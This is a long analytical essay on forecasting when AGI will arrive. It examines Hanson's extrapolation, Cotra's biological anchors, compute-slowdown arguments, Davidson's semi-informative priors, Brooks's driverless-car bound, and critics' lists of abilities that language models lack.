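Mark Xu, writing up his interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, argued against assuming that progress is linear. Their example is a dollar invested at 10% a year, which takes about 241 years to become $10 billion. After 217 years the investor has $1 billion, a tenth of her target. If she multiplies 217 by ten, she will expect the whole process to take about 2,170 years, when she has only 24 years left. Counting powers of ten would give her a better estimate. Her money has to grow tenfold ten times, and each time takes about 24 years, so she is a tenth of the way there when she has $10.

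The computation available for AI has compounded in this way, and Xu and Shulman asked how much there would be after another 372 years of such growth. They assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow with the world economy, at 3.5% a year, to about 10⁵ times its current level. They also assumed that the price of computation would keep falling tenfold every 7.7 years, making computation about 10⁴⁸ times cheaper. Developers could then buy 10⁵³ times as much. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020, so the largest training run in 2392 would use about 10⁷⁶.

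For comparison, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated how many calculations had taken place in the brains of all the animals in evolutionary history. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on her work, gives the figure as 10⁴⁵. Hanson's extrapolation would then allow engineers 10³¹ times as much computation as evolution used to produce human intelligence. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines* argues that such estimates leave out the computation needed to simulate the world the animals lived in. But simulating that world would have to take 10³¹ times as much computation as the brains did to make up the difference. Evolution may also have been lucky, though it would take an enormous amount of luck to account for a difference this large.

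Xu and Shulman concluded that perceived progress must accelerate as inputs grow, with most of it coming near the end. They pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains are more than a tenth the size of ours. Most people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90% of the way to human level, yet more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans had passed before chimpanzees appeared.

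This objection is strong against 372 years but weaker against 142. The same growth over 142 years leads to about 10⁴³ operations, somewhat below the estimate for evolution. That isn't absurd, though Xu and Shulman still thought it extremely high because human designers should be more efficient than evolution.

One reply is that the bottleneck may be ideas rather than computation. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Shulman argued that hardware had contributed more to AI progress than human labour had. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked whether a chatbot like Eliza, a 1960s program that matched phrases, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. If the bottleneck is ideas, most of those 10⁷⁶ operations would be useless, and the comparison with evolution would prove little.

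In the same discussion, the researcher Paul Christiano described evidence from chess that supports both sides. A team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship while spending about 50 times less on computation with modern software, or over 1,000 times less with modern hardware. But no realistic amount of hardware would bring the old software up to the standard of 2015, so by that measure software matters more.

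This reply is hard for Hanson to use, because he has suggested that better algorithms come largely from better hardware, which lets researchers explore more ideas. Anyone else who uses it needs a reason to expect researchers to keep producing ideas at a constant rate for centuries.

Hanson's own writing suggests another reply, that his "centuries" measure an amount of economic growth, so the date depends on how quickly that growth happens. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries are about twenty doublings. He imagined that working copies of human brains might arrive halfway through and make the economy double every month. The remaining ten doublings would then take ten months.

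We can test a version of this extrapolation that counts growth in computation. In Xu and Shulman's illustration, computation for AI grew about a thousandfold in the twenty years for which experts reported 5 to 10% progress. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, estimates that the largest data centre of 2026 would have enough chips to train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, or 40,000 times as many as GPT-3. If each thousandfold increase covers 5% of the distance from GPT-3 to human level, such a model would be only about 8% of the way there.

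### How the surveyed subfields stand now

Analogy is a good subfield for checking this kind of extrapolation, because Mitchell helped define a standard test of it. In the 1980s she and Hofstadter built Copycat, a program for puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?" At the rate of progress she reported in 2012, human-level analogy was 380 years away. About ten years later, a forecaster gave ten such puzzles to one of OpenAI's language models, which solved nine.

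Ten puzzles are a small test, and analogy is a much broader ability than rearranging letters. In 2024 Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis reported that GPT models did much worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, while people still did well. It is therefore open to dispute how far the field still has to go. But at Mitchell's rate, the field would have covered only 2.5% of the distance in ten years, and language models clearly did better than that.

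Progress in language was faster still. Cardie's 20% in twenty years was among the most optimistic answers, and it implies another 10% by 2023. By then it was becoming hard to find a language task at which the best models were clearly worse than humans. Husfeldt's answer about explanation, under 0.5%, also looks too low, since chatbots now produce readable explanations of almost anything. They don't always explain how they reached their own answers, though, which may be what he had in mind.

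Dollar's answer about robotic grasping has held up better, since robots still struggle with objects that a child could pick up. He did report that his field was accelerating. But grasping is mostly a physical skill, so a machine could lack it and still count as AGI.

Hanson has shortened his forecast to a median of about 2150, which he gave in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* He was writing when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, but was "pretty sure it won't be in the next thirty years". He argued that impressive demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950; one set of them had persuaded him to leave physics for AI in 1983. He preferred to watch what the world pays for. It pays far more for human workers than for machines, and far more for machines than for AI, whose share had been tiny for a long time and was rising very slowly.

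Revenue is a more objective measure of progress than an expert's impression, but the forecast depends just as much on whether growth is assumed to be linear or exponential. In the two years from early 2023, the annualised revenue of Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, rose by roughly $20 billion each quarter. Suppose that AI able to do all remote work would bring in $20 trillion a year. Nvidia's revenue would take about 250 years to reach that level if it kept rising by the same dollar amount each quarter, but only seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same annual percentage rate as in that period.

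### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Biological Anchors, forecast AGI from the inputs needed to build it. She made several guesses at how much computation it would take to train an AGI, most based on the human brain and one on evolution, and weighted each guess. She then estimated how fast developers' "effective computation" would grow, meaning the amount of computation they use multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the computation doubles effective computation. Her median date for AGI was in the early 2050s.

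According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of chips but greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She assumed that their efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but later data put the improvement at about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she expected effective computation to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one.

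Cotra relied mainly on a paper about image recognition, which found that in 2019 a program needed 44 times less computation than in 2012 to reach the same accuracy. She lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad ability. She warned readers that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. Later work suggested that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on old, easy ones.

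According to the retrospective, her date was about twenty years too late, but AGI has not arrived, so the retrospective is comparing her forecast with newer forecasts. The data have refuted her growth rate, and when the analyst John Crox put the corrected rates into a later version of her model, it gave 2030. But nobody yet knows whether her guesses about how much computation AGI needs were any good. The new growth rates are uncertain too. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware progress* estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 4.5 a year rather than 3.

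The model can also produce long timelines if its inputs grow more slowly. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that replacing some of Cotra's growth rates with lower ones from superforecasters gives only about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070.

### What happens if the inputs stop growing

Someone can accept all of this and still expect AGI to take a long time. Rapid growth in computation cannot last, and if progress has depended on it, progress should slow when that growth does.

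*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems has been growing by a factor of about 3.55 a year. Cheaper computation accounts for a factor of about 1.4, and increased spending accounts for the rest. The largest system of 2026 would cost $22 to $28 billion. At the same pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Investors will probably refuse to pay $770 billion unless AI has become enormously profitable. If spending levels off after 2028, computing power would grow by a factor of only 1.4 a year. It would have increased about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

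The post adds that developers will run short of text. A model trained on the 2028 system might ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Large datasets in 2025 held about 40 trillion, and repeating the same text has diminishing returns.

Readers of the post questioned some of the numbers. Chip makers might accept lower profits when demand flattens, which the post's author thought would shorten the timeline by about three years. One reader expected computation to keep growing by a factor of 1.56 a year because factories would go on producing more chips. That would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045.

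Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has found several limits that may slow the growth of training computation at about the same time. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of that growth since 2018. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that runs of more than nine months are not worthwhile, because better chips and methods become available in the meantime, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger projects take longer to build, and that investors unsure of their returns will want to see how one system does before they pay for the next.

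But Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* argues that growth could continue to the end of the decade. It estimates that American power supplies could support a training run of between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³⁰ operations by then. Its overall estimate is 2 × 10²⁹, with electricity likely to run short before chips do. That would be as large a jump from the models of the time as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) estimates that staying on trend would cost hundreds of billions of dollars for the largest models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

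The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the returns to computation are also getting worse. Developers now get many of their gains by training models on problems with checkable answers, which helps mainly with tasks such as mathematics and coding, and by letting them compute for longer on each question, which makes every answer more expensive. In *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* (2026), he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" and guessed that scaling might matter about half as much as before.

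*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that flat investment would not stop progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, effective computation grows 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate even when computation grows more slowly, which is doubtful, because researchers need computation to test their ideas. A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that if companies stopped adding computers and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in two or three years.

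These arguments imply delays of years or decades. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates when AI will succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month. The estimate moves from 2029 to 2033 after accounting for OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computation, and the delays are longer for longer tasks and higher reliability.

A slowdown implies that AGI is centuries away only if we add other assumptions. Suppose that AGI needs as much computation as evolution used, 10⁴⁵ operations, and that developers reach 5 × 10²⁸ in 2028. If effective computation then grows by a factor of only 1.4 a year, they reach 10⁴⁵ in about 2140. If algorithms also improve by the 30% a year that Cotra assumed, the date is the early 2090s, and if algorithms improve threefold a year, it is the 2050s. But if hardware and algorithms both stop improving and spending grows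 only as fast as the world economy, at 3.5% a year, reaching 10⁴⁵ takes more than a thousand years. A long halt in hardware progress is plausible, because chips cannot become cheaper and more efficient forever. But for AGI to be centuries away, algorithms would also have to stall, and AGI would have to require far more computation than the largest systems can supply.

Ord gives that combination little weight, even though he expects scaling to slow. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and gives 2038 as his median date for it. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves about a 10% chance that it takes more than a century or never comes.

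## Estimating from how often past inventions succeeded

Hanson's method requires someone to judge how far AI has come. Tom Davidson tried to avoid that judgement in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year she learns how many researchers worked on AI, how much computation they used, and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability she should assign to AGI arriving by various dates.

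### From failed years to a date

The simplest version uses only the number of failed years. It starts from a problem posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. If you go by the share of past successes, you will be certain after two sunrises, which is too confident. Laplace's rule in effect adds two imaginary observations, one success and one failure. After two sunrises you then have three successes in four observations, so the chance of a third sunrise is 3/4.

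For AGI, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and all 64 trials through the end of 2020 failed. Adding Laplace's two imaginary observations, one of them a success, makes one success in 66 trials, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66.

Davidson changes the number of imaginary failures. He begins with a first-trial probability, *f*, which is the chance of success assigned to the first year of effort before any result is known. One imaginary success and 1/*f* − 1 imaginary failures produce that starting chance. The rest follows in four steps:

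1. After *n* real failures there are *n* + 1/*f* observations, and one is a success. The next year's chance of success is 1/(*n* + 1/*f*).
2. The next year's chance of failure is therefore (*n* + 1/*f* − 1)/(*n* + 1/*f*).
3. If that year does fail, *n* goes up by one, and the chance that the following year also fails is (*n* + 1/*f*)/(*n* + 1/*f* + 1).
4. To get the chance of no success in *m* further years, multiply *m* of these fractions. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (*n* + 1/*f* − 1)/(*n* + 1/*f* − 1 + *m*).

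This last fraction equals one half at the median, where *m* = *n* + 1/*f* − 1. With Laplace's *f* of 1/2, the median at the end of 2020 was 65 years away. With an *f* of 1/300, which is Davidson's central value, it was 363 years away, and the chance of AGI by 2100 was 80/443, or 18%.

| First-trial probability | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 55% | 2085 |
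| 1/50 | 12% | 41% | 2133 |
| 1/100 | 9% | 33% | 2183 |
| 1/300 | 4% | 18% | 2383 |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 7% | 3083 |

So the same method and the same 64 failures give a median wait of decades or centuries, depending on *f*. The failure to build AGI since 1956 adds little to that wait, although people sometimes argue from it that AGI must be very far off. With an *f* of 1/300, the median wait was already 299 years in 1956, and 64 years of failure raised it only to 363. Davidson concludes that the failures so far cannot justify a chance much below 5% by 2036. Anyone who goes lower must have another reason, such as a belief that AGI looked extremely hard before anyone tried.

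Laplace's own value is too optimistic. It implies a 50% chance that researchers would have built AGI in their first year, and a 91% chance within ten. It also gives different answers for different units of time. If we count in months, the first month has a 50% chance, and the chance within ten years rises to 99%. Davidson avoids this by choosing *f* to fit a judgement about a whole period, such as a 25% chance in the first century. If he switched from years to months, he would lower *f* to keep that chance the same.

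### Davidson's four reference classes

Davidson chose *f* by comparing AGI with four reference classes, which are sets of past cases judged similar enough to a new one to give it a starting probability.

Davidson gave most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. His shorter account, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, gives examples. In 1930 physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force, and by 1951 there was a nuclear power plant. Nobody had managed sustained, controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine before 1900, and in 1969 people landed on the Moon. Given this record, he wanted to give AGI at least a 5% chance in its first 50 years, which requires an *f* of about 1/1000 or more. A more generous 50% chance in 50 years gives 1/50. But a list of successes leaves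 out the fields that failed. He tried to correct for this with a conservative estimate of 25% in the first 100 years, which gives 1/300.

The second class is technology that transforms work and society. Davidson counted two cases in the last 10,000 years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. That would suggest a chance of 1 in 5,000 per year, but technology improves much faster now than in ancient times. He therefore made each year's chance proportional to that year's technological progress, which raised the figure for 1957 to between 1/130 and 1/40. AGI is only one of the developments that might transform society, so its chance should be lower. He took this class to suggest that *f* should be at most about 1/100. Two cases are very little evidence for a rate, and the correction for faster progress raises the annual chance by a factor of about 40 or more.

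Davidson used the third class, other technologies that scientists are now working towards, to check for overconfidence. If scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and each had a high chance of success per year, we should expect several to succeed every decade, which rarely happens. He derived an upper limit of 1/100 on the yearly chance by assuming that fewer than 0.5 technologies would succeed per decade on average, and 1/300 by assuming fewer than 0.25.

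The last class is well-known mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. This class had the best data of the four, but Davidson gave it the least weight because he doubted that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which puts the median anywhere from 2183 to 3083. He said he would pick about 1/300, perhaps higher, if he had to choose one number. He calls all four arguments "fairly weak".

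### Counting researchers and computation

A year of AI research in 1960 involved far fewer people and much less computation than a year in 2020. Davidson allowed for this by redefining a trial as a percentage rise in one of these inputs. He used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI needs, and because research tends to have diminishing returns.

The number of researchers in a typical field grows by about 4% a year. Davidson therefore treated a 4% rise in the total research done so far as one trial, with the same *f* of 1/300. In his preferred data, AI research grew by 11% a year, so each year counts as between two and three trials. This raises the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

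To convert research into computation, he used the same 44-fold reduction in the computation needed for image recognition that Cotra relied on. Total research had roughly doubled over the seven years of that reduction, so he inferred that a 1% rise in research was worth about a 5% rise in computation. One trial then became a rise of a little over 20% in the computation used for the largest training run. With an *f* of 1/300, this gave a 7% chance by 2036 if developers spent up to $100 million on a training run, and about 13% if they spent up to $100 billion. He also tried estimates based on the computation done by a human brain or by evolution. Most were higher, and his average for computation was 15%.

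Davidson combined all these versions. He initially gave 30% weight each to calendar years, researchers and computation, and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then moved weight away from the versions that had made AGI by 2020 most likely. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low estimates were 1% and 5%, and his high estimates were 18% and 35%.

### What is left for later centuries

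If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2100, it has an 80% chance of arriving later or never. The probability that AGI is impossible starts at 10% and rises a little with each failure. That leaves a probability of roughly two thirds that AGI arrives after 2100, which seems to support people who expect it to take centuries.

But how that probability spreads over later dates depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Suppose the number of AI researchers grows at the typical rate until about 2100 and then stays constant. Until then, counting trials by the amount of research gives the same probabilities as counting them by years. As of 1956, both methods give a 67% chance that AGI takes more than 150 years. Counting years gives a 47% chance that it takes between 150 and 1,200 years and a 20% chance that it takes longer. Counting research gives an 11% chance that it takes between 150 and 1,200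 years and a 56% chance that it takes longer, including a 41% chance that it takes more than 1.2 million years.

This happens because a constant number of researchers takes longer and longer to add another 4% to all previous research. The calendar version makes "centuries" likely only by assuming that a year of effort in 2500 counts as much as one in 2000. If proportional growth in effort matters instead, AGI is more likely either to arrive while the field is growing or, if it hasn't arrived by the time growth stops, to take many thousands of years.

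The forecast for the far future also depends on how quickly failures should lower our estimate. Davidson considered halving the imaginary success while keeping *f* at 1/300, so that each real failure counts for twice as much. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls only slightly, from 4.2% to 3.6%, but in the calendar version, the chance that AGI takes more than 1,200 years rises from 20% to 33%.

### Rerunning the computation version

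Since 2020, computation has grown faster than Davidson's main scenarios assumed. If the most expensive training run in 2036 cost $1 billion, his forecast of chip prices implied that it would use about 22,000 times as much computation as GPT-3, which he put at 3 × 10²³ operations. *Slowdown After 2028* estimated 4 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest system of 2026, already about 13,000 times as many as GPT-3.

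The figures below are calculated with Davidson's formula, but he did not report them. His assumptions imply about 193 failed trials from 1956 to 2020, and growth to 2026 adds about 45 more, assuming nobody has built AGI. With an *f* of 1/300, the median date for AGI is now 537 trials away. If computing power grows 3.55-fold a year until 2028 and then slows to 1.4-fold, as in the scenario discussed earlier, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 4%, and the median is around 2357. Even if 3.55-fold growth never slowed, the median would be around 2115.

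The 2357 date implies that computation would by then have grown by a factor of about 10⁴⁹, to more than 10⁷⁶ operations. That is about as much as Xu and Shulman derived from Hanson's forecast, and their objection applies here too. Davidson acknowledges that his framework cannot handle an end-point, meaning an amount of effort by which AGI would very probably exist.

For people who believe in an end-point, he suggested spreading the probability evenly over powers of ten. He put 80% between 10²¹ operations, enough to run a human brain for about two weeks, and 10⁴¹, a draft estimate for evolution (lower than the 10⁴⁵ given earlier). He put the other 20% above that range. The largest system of 2026 has passed more than six of those twenty powers of ten. With the same evidence and growth path as before, this version gives a 12% chance by 2036 and a median around 2083. The median is more than 270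 years earlier because of a different assumption about how much computation AGI might need.

### Objections to the method

Critics can object to Davidson's choice of classes. Reviewers suggested several alternatives, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Someone who thought these ambitions were the best comparison would choose a very low *f*, or put a lot of weight on AGI being impossible. Davidson would answer that most experts think AGI is feasible, that a large field is working on it, and that the human brain shows general intelligence to be possible. These are good reasons not to treat AGI like alchemy, but they don't settle whether *f* should be 1/100 or 1/1000. Using several classes makes the choice less arbitrary, though the forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

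The judgements are also too rough to reflect small changes in the definition of AGI. A forecaster could easily choose the same *f* for a machine that does 90% of cognitive tasks and for one that does 99%, even though survey respondents expect the two machines to arrive decades apart.

The start date matters less than one might expect. With an *f* of 1/300, starting the count in 2000, around when computers as powerful as a brain first became affordable, gives a 4.8% chance by 2036 instead of 4.2%. Starting in 1650, when philosophers were beginning to describe thought as a system of symbols, gives 2.3%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, gives only 0.2%, but this counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year today. When Davidson weighted years by technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as 139 trials, and the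 chance by 2036 was 3.1%. The median is 2339 for a start in 2000 and 2522 for the weighted start in 5000 BC. So the start date can move the median by almost two centuries, but the median is still centuries away unless *f* is also higher.

A third objection is that AGI may require several abilities or breakthroughs rather than a single one. Success in 1957 would then be far less likely than in 1970, but Davidson's basic formula makes success most likely in the first year. He therefore tried a version in which researchers must achieve several independent goals. He kept the chance of success in the first century at 25% and assumed only that at least one goal remained in 2020. The chance of success by 2036 then rose from 4.2% with one goal to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring more goals makes early success less likely, so more of the 25% falls in later decades.

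The estimate is much later if we claim to know that several goals remain. Suppose that three do, that researchers have worked on each since 1956, and that Laplace's optimistic rule applies to each separately. Each goal then has a 20% chance of being achieved by 2036, but the chance of achieving all three by then is only 0.8%. The median for achieving all three is about 250 years away, compared with 65 years for one.

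This is a simple way to get "centuries" from optimistic assumptions, but it depends on the goals being independent. If researchers had already achieved 997 of 1,000 goals, the calculation would treat the last three as no easier than if they had achieved none. The broad gains from language models make independence doubtful.

One academic reviewer of the report thought that the chance of AGI by 2036 was not very interesting in itself and should be tied to decisions. Suppose a funder has five forecasts that she finds equally plausible. Four put AGI far away and one puts it near. Funding safety research is worth 3 to her if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while keeping the money is worth 1 either way. The expected utility of funding is 3/5, which is less than 1, so by the standard rule she should keep the money. But she might prefer to minimise her greatest possible regret, where regret is how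 far her choice falls short of the best one. Her regret could be as high as 2 if she keeps the money but only 1 if she funds the research, so this rule favours funding it.

Davidson's method averages the forecasts into one probability, which is enough to apply the first rule but loses information needed to apply the second. To compare the rules properly, he would have had to list possible actions and estimate their value, a much larger project. The objection is a useful warning to anyone who bases plans on a median, since neither rule in the example uses one.

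### Updating on the evidence it leaves out

Davidson calls his result a prior, meaning a probability to start from before considering further evidence. He excluded evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, along with experts' forecasts and theorems from computer science. He thought that the gap between the systems of the time and AGI should lower the probability of AGI in the next few years, and that expert surveys and Cotra's work on computation should raise it for the coming decades.

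If we assume that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025, Davidson's central estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%, because the person in isolation has only heard about more failures. During the same years, many forecasters moved their predicted dates much closer because they had seen what language models could do. The 4.6% figure ignores that evidence, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a forecast in 2026.

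We can still use it to ask how strong the missing evidence has to be. A 4.6% chance means odds of about 1 to 21 that AGI arrives by 2036. Suppose the progress so far is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The odds become about 10 to 21, or roughly 33%. For an even chance, the progress would have to be about 21 times as likely. A skeptic can accept the prior and argue that the true ratio is close to one, for instance because recent progress has done little to supply abilities that current systems lack.

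## Arguments from missing abilities and undiscovered ideas

Skeptics who discount recent progress usually argue that AGI needs some ability that AI systems still lack, that nobody knows how to give it to them, and that AGI is therefore far off. Both premises may be true, but the conclusion also requires an estimate of how long it will take to develop that ability. Some skeptics take that estimate from experts on a narrower problem or from the history of mathematics, and others don't give one.

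### Driving as a lower bound

In 2019 Rodney Brooks based his estimate for AGI on a forecast about driverless cars. He reasoned that a machine with human-level general intelligence should be able to drive a car, so AGI cannot arrive before self-driving cars do. He meant cars that could go anywhere at any time without human help, which engineers call level 5. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and then ran the start-up Aurora, had said that driverless cars would join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI would take at least that long, and probably much longer, because driving is a small part of what people can do.

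The inference is valid. If AGI includes the ability to drive anywhere, AGI by 2040 can be no more likely than a level 5 car by 2040. But the car doesn't have to come first, because a general system might be the first machine that can drive anywhere. Abilities have arrived together before, as when language models improved translation, summarising and question answering all at once. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 will therefore say that Urmson's estimate is too late, while Brooks will say that the AGI forecast is too early. At least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, but the inference doesn't establish which.

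Urmson may also have been predicting when the technology would be widely deployed, not when it would be invented. A reader of Brooks's post quoted Urmson's fuller remarks, in which he expected small deployments within five years and a gradual spread over the following 30 to 50. The time companies spend building cars and persuading customers doesn't delay the invention. Brooks replied that the early services would run only in limited areas and that Urmson thought level 5 was still decades away. Even on that reading, the bound falls between 2049 and 2069. This seriously challenges forecasts of AGI in 2030, but it doesn't explain why Brooks said 2300.

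In 2019, Brooks said a service counts as a driverless taxi only if it has no safety driver, lets members of the public choose a destination and pay, and shares ordinary streets with human drivers. At the time, he wrote, every trial in the world still had a safety driver or steward on board. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a service that met these conditions in Phoenix in 2020, and by the start of 2026 it also carried passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Amazon's Zoox was giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco, and Baidu ran driverless taxis in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. The small deployments had come on Urmson's schedule, but he had also talked of tens of thousands of vehicles within five years, and Waymo still had only a few thousand.

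In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviews the dated predictions he has tracked since 2018. He thinks they have "held up pretty well" and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic. He considers Waymo the clear leader in self-driving taxis in the United States and Zoox a distant second, and he calls Tesla's service a facade. General Motors shut down Cruise, an earlier leader, in December 2024. Brooks also has a scoring category for achievements that look complete but depend on people whom the companies don't mention.

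A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed one such dependence when it turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Drivers there are supposed to treat a dark light as a stop sign, but many Waymo cars kept waiting and blocked busy intersections. Waymo explained that its cars are designed to follow the rule but sometimes ask a person to confirm, and that the outage had produced more requests than its staff could answer quickly. The company paused the service and sent the cars back to their depots. Brooks also describes an app through which Waymo pays people about $20 to fix minor problems, such as a door that a passenger left open.

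This shows that the cars depended on people in a situation most human drivers can handle, though it is less clear how much. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and said that the confirmation requests were a precaution from its early deployment, which it was now cutting back. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business is profitable. To judge how much the cars depended on people, outsiders would need to know both that rate and how often the cars would have gone wrong without an answer. Nobody has shown a car that can drive anywhere without help, so AI has not yet passed Brooks's bound.

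Brooks called driving a "very low bound" on AGI, meaning that most of the work would remain once machines could drive, but the bound may be much higher than he thought. Since then, AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad while driverless cars still needed help with broken traffic lights. If driving is one of the harder things for a machine to learn, level 5 might arrive only shortly before AGI. AGI also requires the ability to do nearly all cognitive tasks, but not every one, so a system could conceivably qualify without being able to drive.

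### AGI as an unsolved mathematical problem

In 2022 a contributor to LessWrong defended a median estimate that AGI is hundreds of years away. The contributor defined AGI as programs that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, and gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 50 years and more than a 25% chance of taking more than 500 years.

The post describes two routes to AGI. One is to copy the brain, but neuroscientists cannot yet properly simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. The other is to keep improving machine learning, which the contributor thought would require several new ideas. In the contributor's view, building the internet was an engineering problem because the necessary technology already existed, whereas building AGI is more like proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that has been open since 1859. Nobody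 can tell how much work remains, and some mathematical problems stay open for a thousand years.

Readers objected that machine learning had improved year after year, while mathematicians can work on a conjecture for decades without knowing whether they are any closer. This weakens the comparison, though a defender can reply that steady progress on measurable tasks might not bring researchers closer to the missing ideas.

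The contributor also listed six deficiencies of GPT-3, roughly in order of importance. One reader predicted that this passage would age very poorly and suggested returning to it in 2025.

| GPT-3's deficiency | What developers have added since | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No concern for correctness | Training on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers | Confident false statements |
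| No extra computation on hard prompts | Models that write out more working for harder problems | Poor judgement of how much working a problem needs |
| No memory outside the prompt | Prompts hundreds of times longer, saved notes, searches of past conversations | Little lasting change to the model from experience |
| No use of tools | Agents that search, run programs and respond to the results | Mistakes that accumulate over long tasks |
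| No thought outside a prompt | Software that keeps calling the model for hours | Dependence on something to start it |
| No knowledge of being a model | Training and instructions that give it this information | Unreliable knowledge of its own abilities |

Developers have made the most obvious progress on tools. The contributor's example of something GPT-3 could not do was to run some code, get an error, look the error up and correct the code. It was hard to see how a system that produces one token at a time could do this. Developers found a simple solution, in which a program adds the tool's output to the text and the model continues from there. Coding agents now routinely run code and correct errors this way.

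The use of extra computation on hard problems has a similar history. The contributor objected that a model would do the same amount of computation for each token, even if some tokens needed more thought. That is still largely true of language models, but a model can do more computation on a hard problem by writing more tokens. In 2022 people were already getting better answers by telling models to "think step by step", and in 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work this way. In simple terms, developers let such a model attempt many problems with checkable answers, then adjust it to favour the kinds of working that led to correct ones.

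The same training also improves correctness, but less so when answers are hard to check. Abram Demski described this problem in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with fellow researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. When he asked models to prove new theorems, they often produced plausible proofs that assumed what they were meant to show. Newer versions still made these errors, but the errors were harder to spot. Software can now check proofs written in a formal language, but there is no equivalent for a business plan or a medical history.

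The last two deficiencies matter less. An employee who thought about work only when given a task could still do most jobs, and it takes only one sentence of instructions to tell a model that it is a model.

The contributor had anticipated fixes of this kind and dismissed them as brittle. The contributor argued that correct answers to hard mathematical problems have an elegant simplicity, so an approach this clumsy could never lead to AGI. But the definition in the post only requires a program to do the job at a certain price, and a clumsy program can do that if it rarely fails. Tool use and step-by-step reasoning both began as prompting tricks. Developers then trained models to do them, and they became much more reliable, so it seems fair to count them as solutions.

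Memory is the clearest case of a problem with a workaround but no solution. A model can summarise its work and read the summary later, but it loses whatever the summary leaves out. The contributor was right that notes in English cannot restore everything the model had computed.

The list described GPT-3 mostly accurately, but it was a poor guide to how long the flaws would take to fix. The contributor had written that nobody could know how many years that would take, which is hard to reconcile with more than 90% confidence that AGI would take over 50 years. The forecast could still be correct, since AGI hasn't arrived and the post allowed for flaws it hadn't listed.

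### What critics say is missing now

Newer lists concentrate on how AI systems learn. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, names six unsolved research problems:

- **Hierarchical planning:** dividing a task such as making a sandwich into smaller tasks, and adjusting when a cat blocks the way to the bread.
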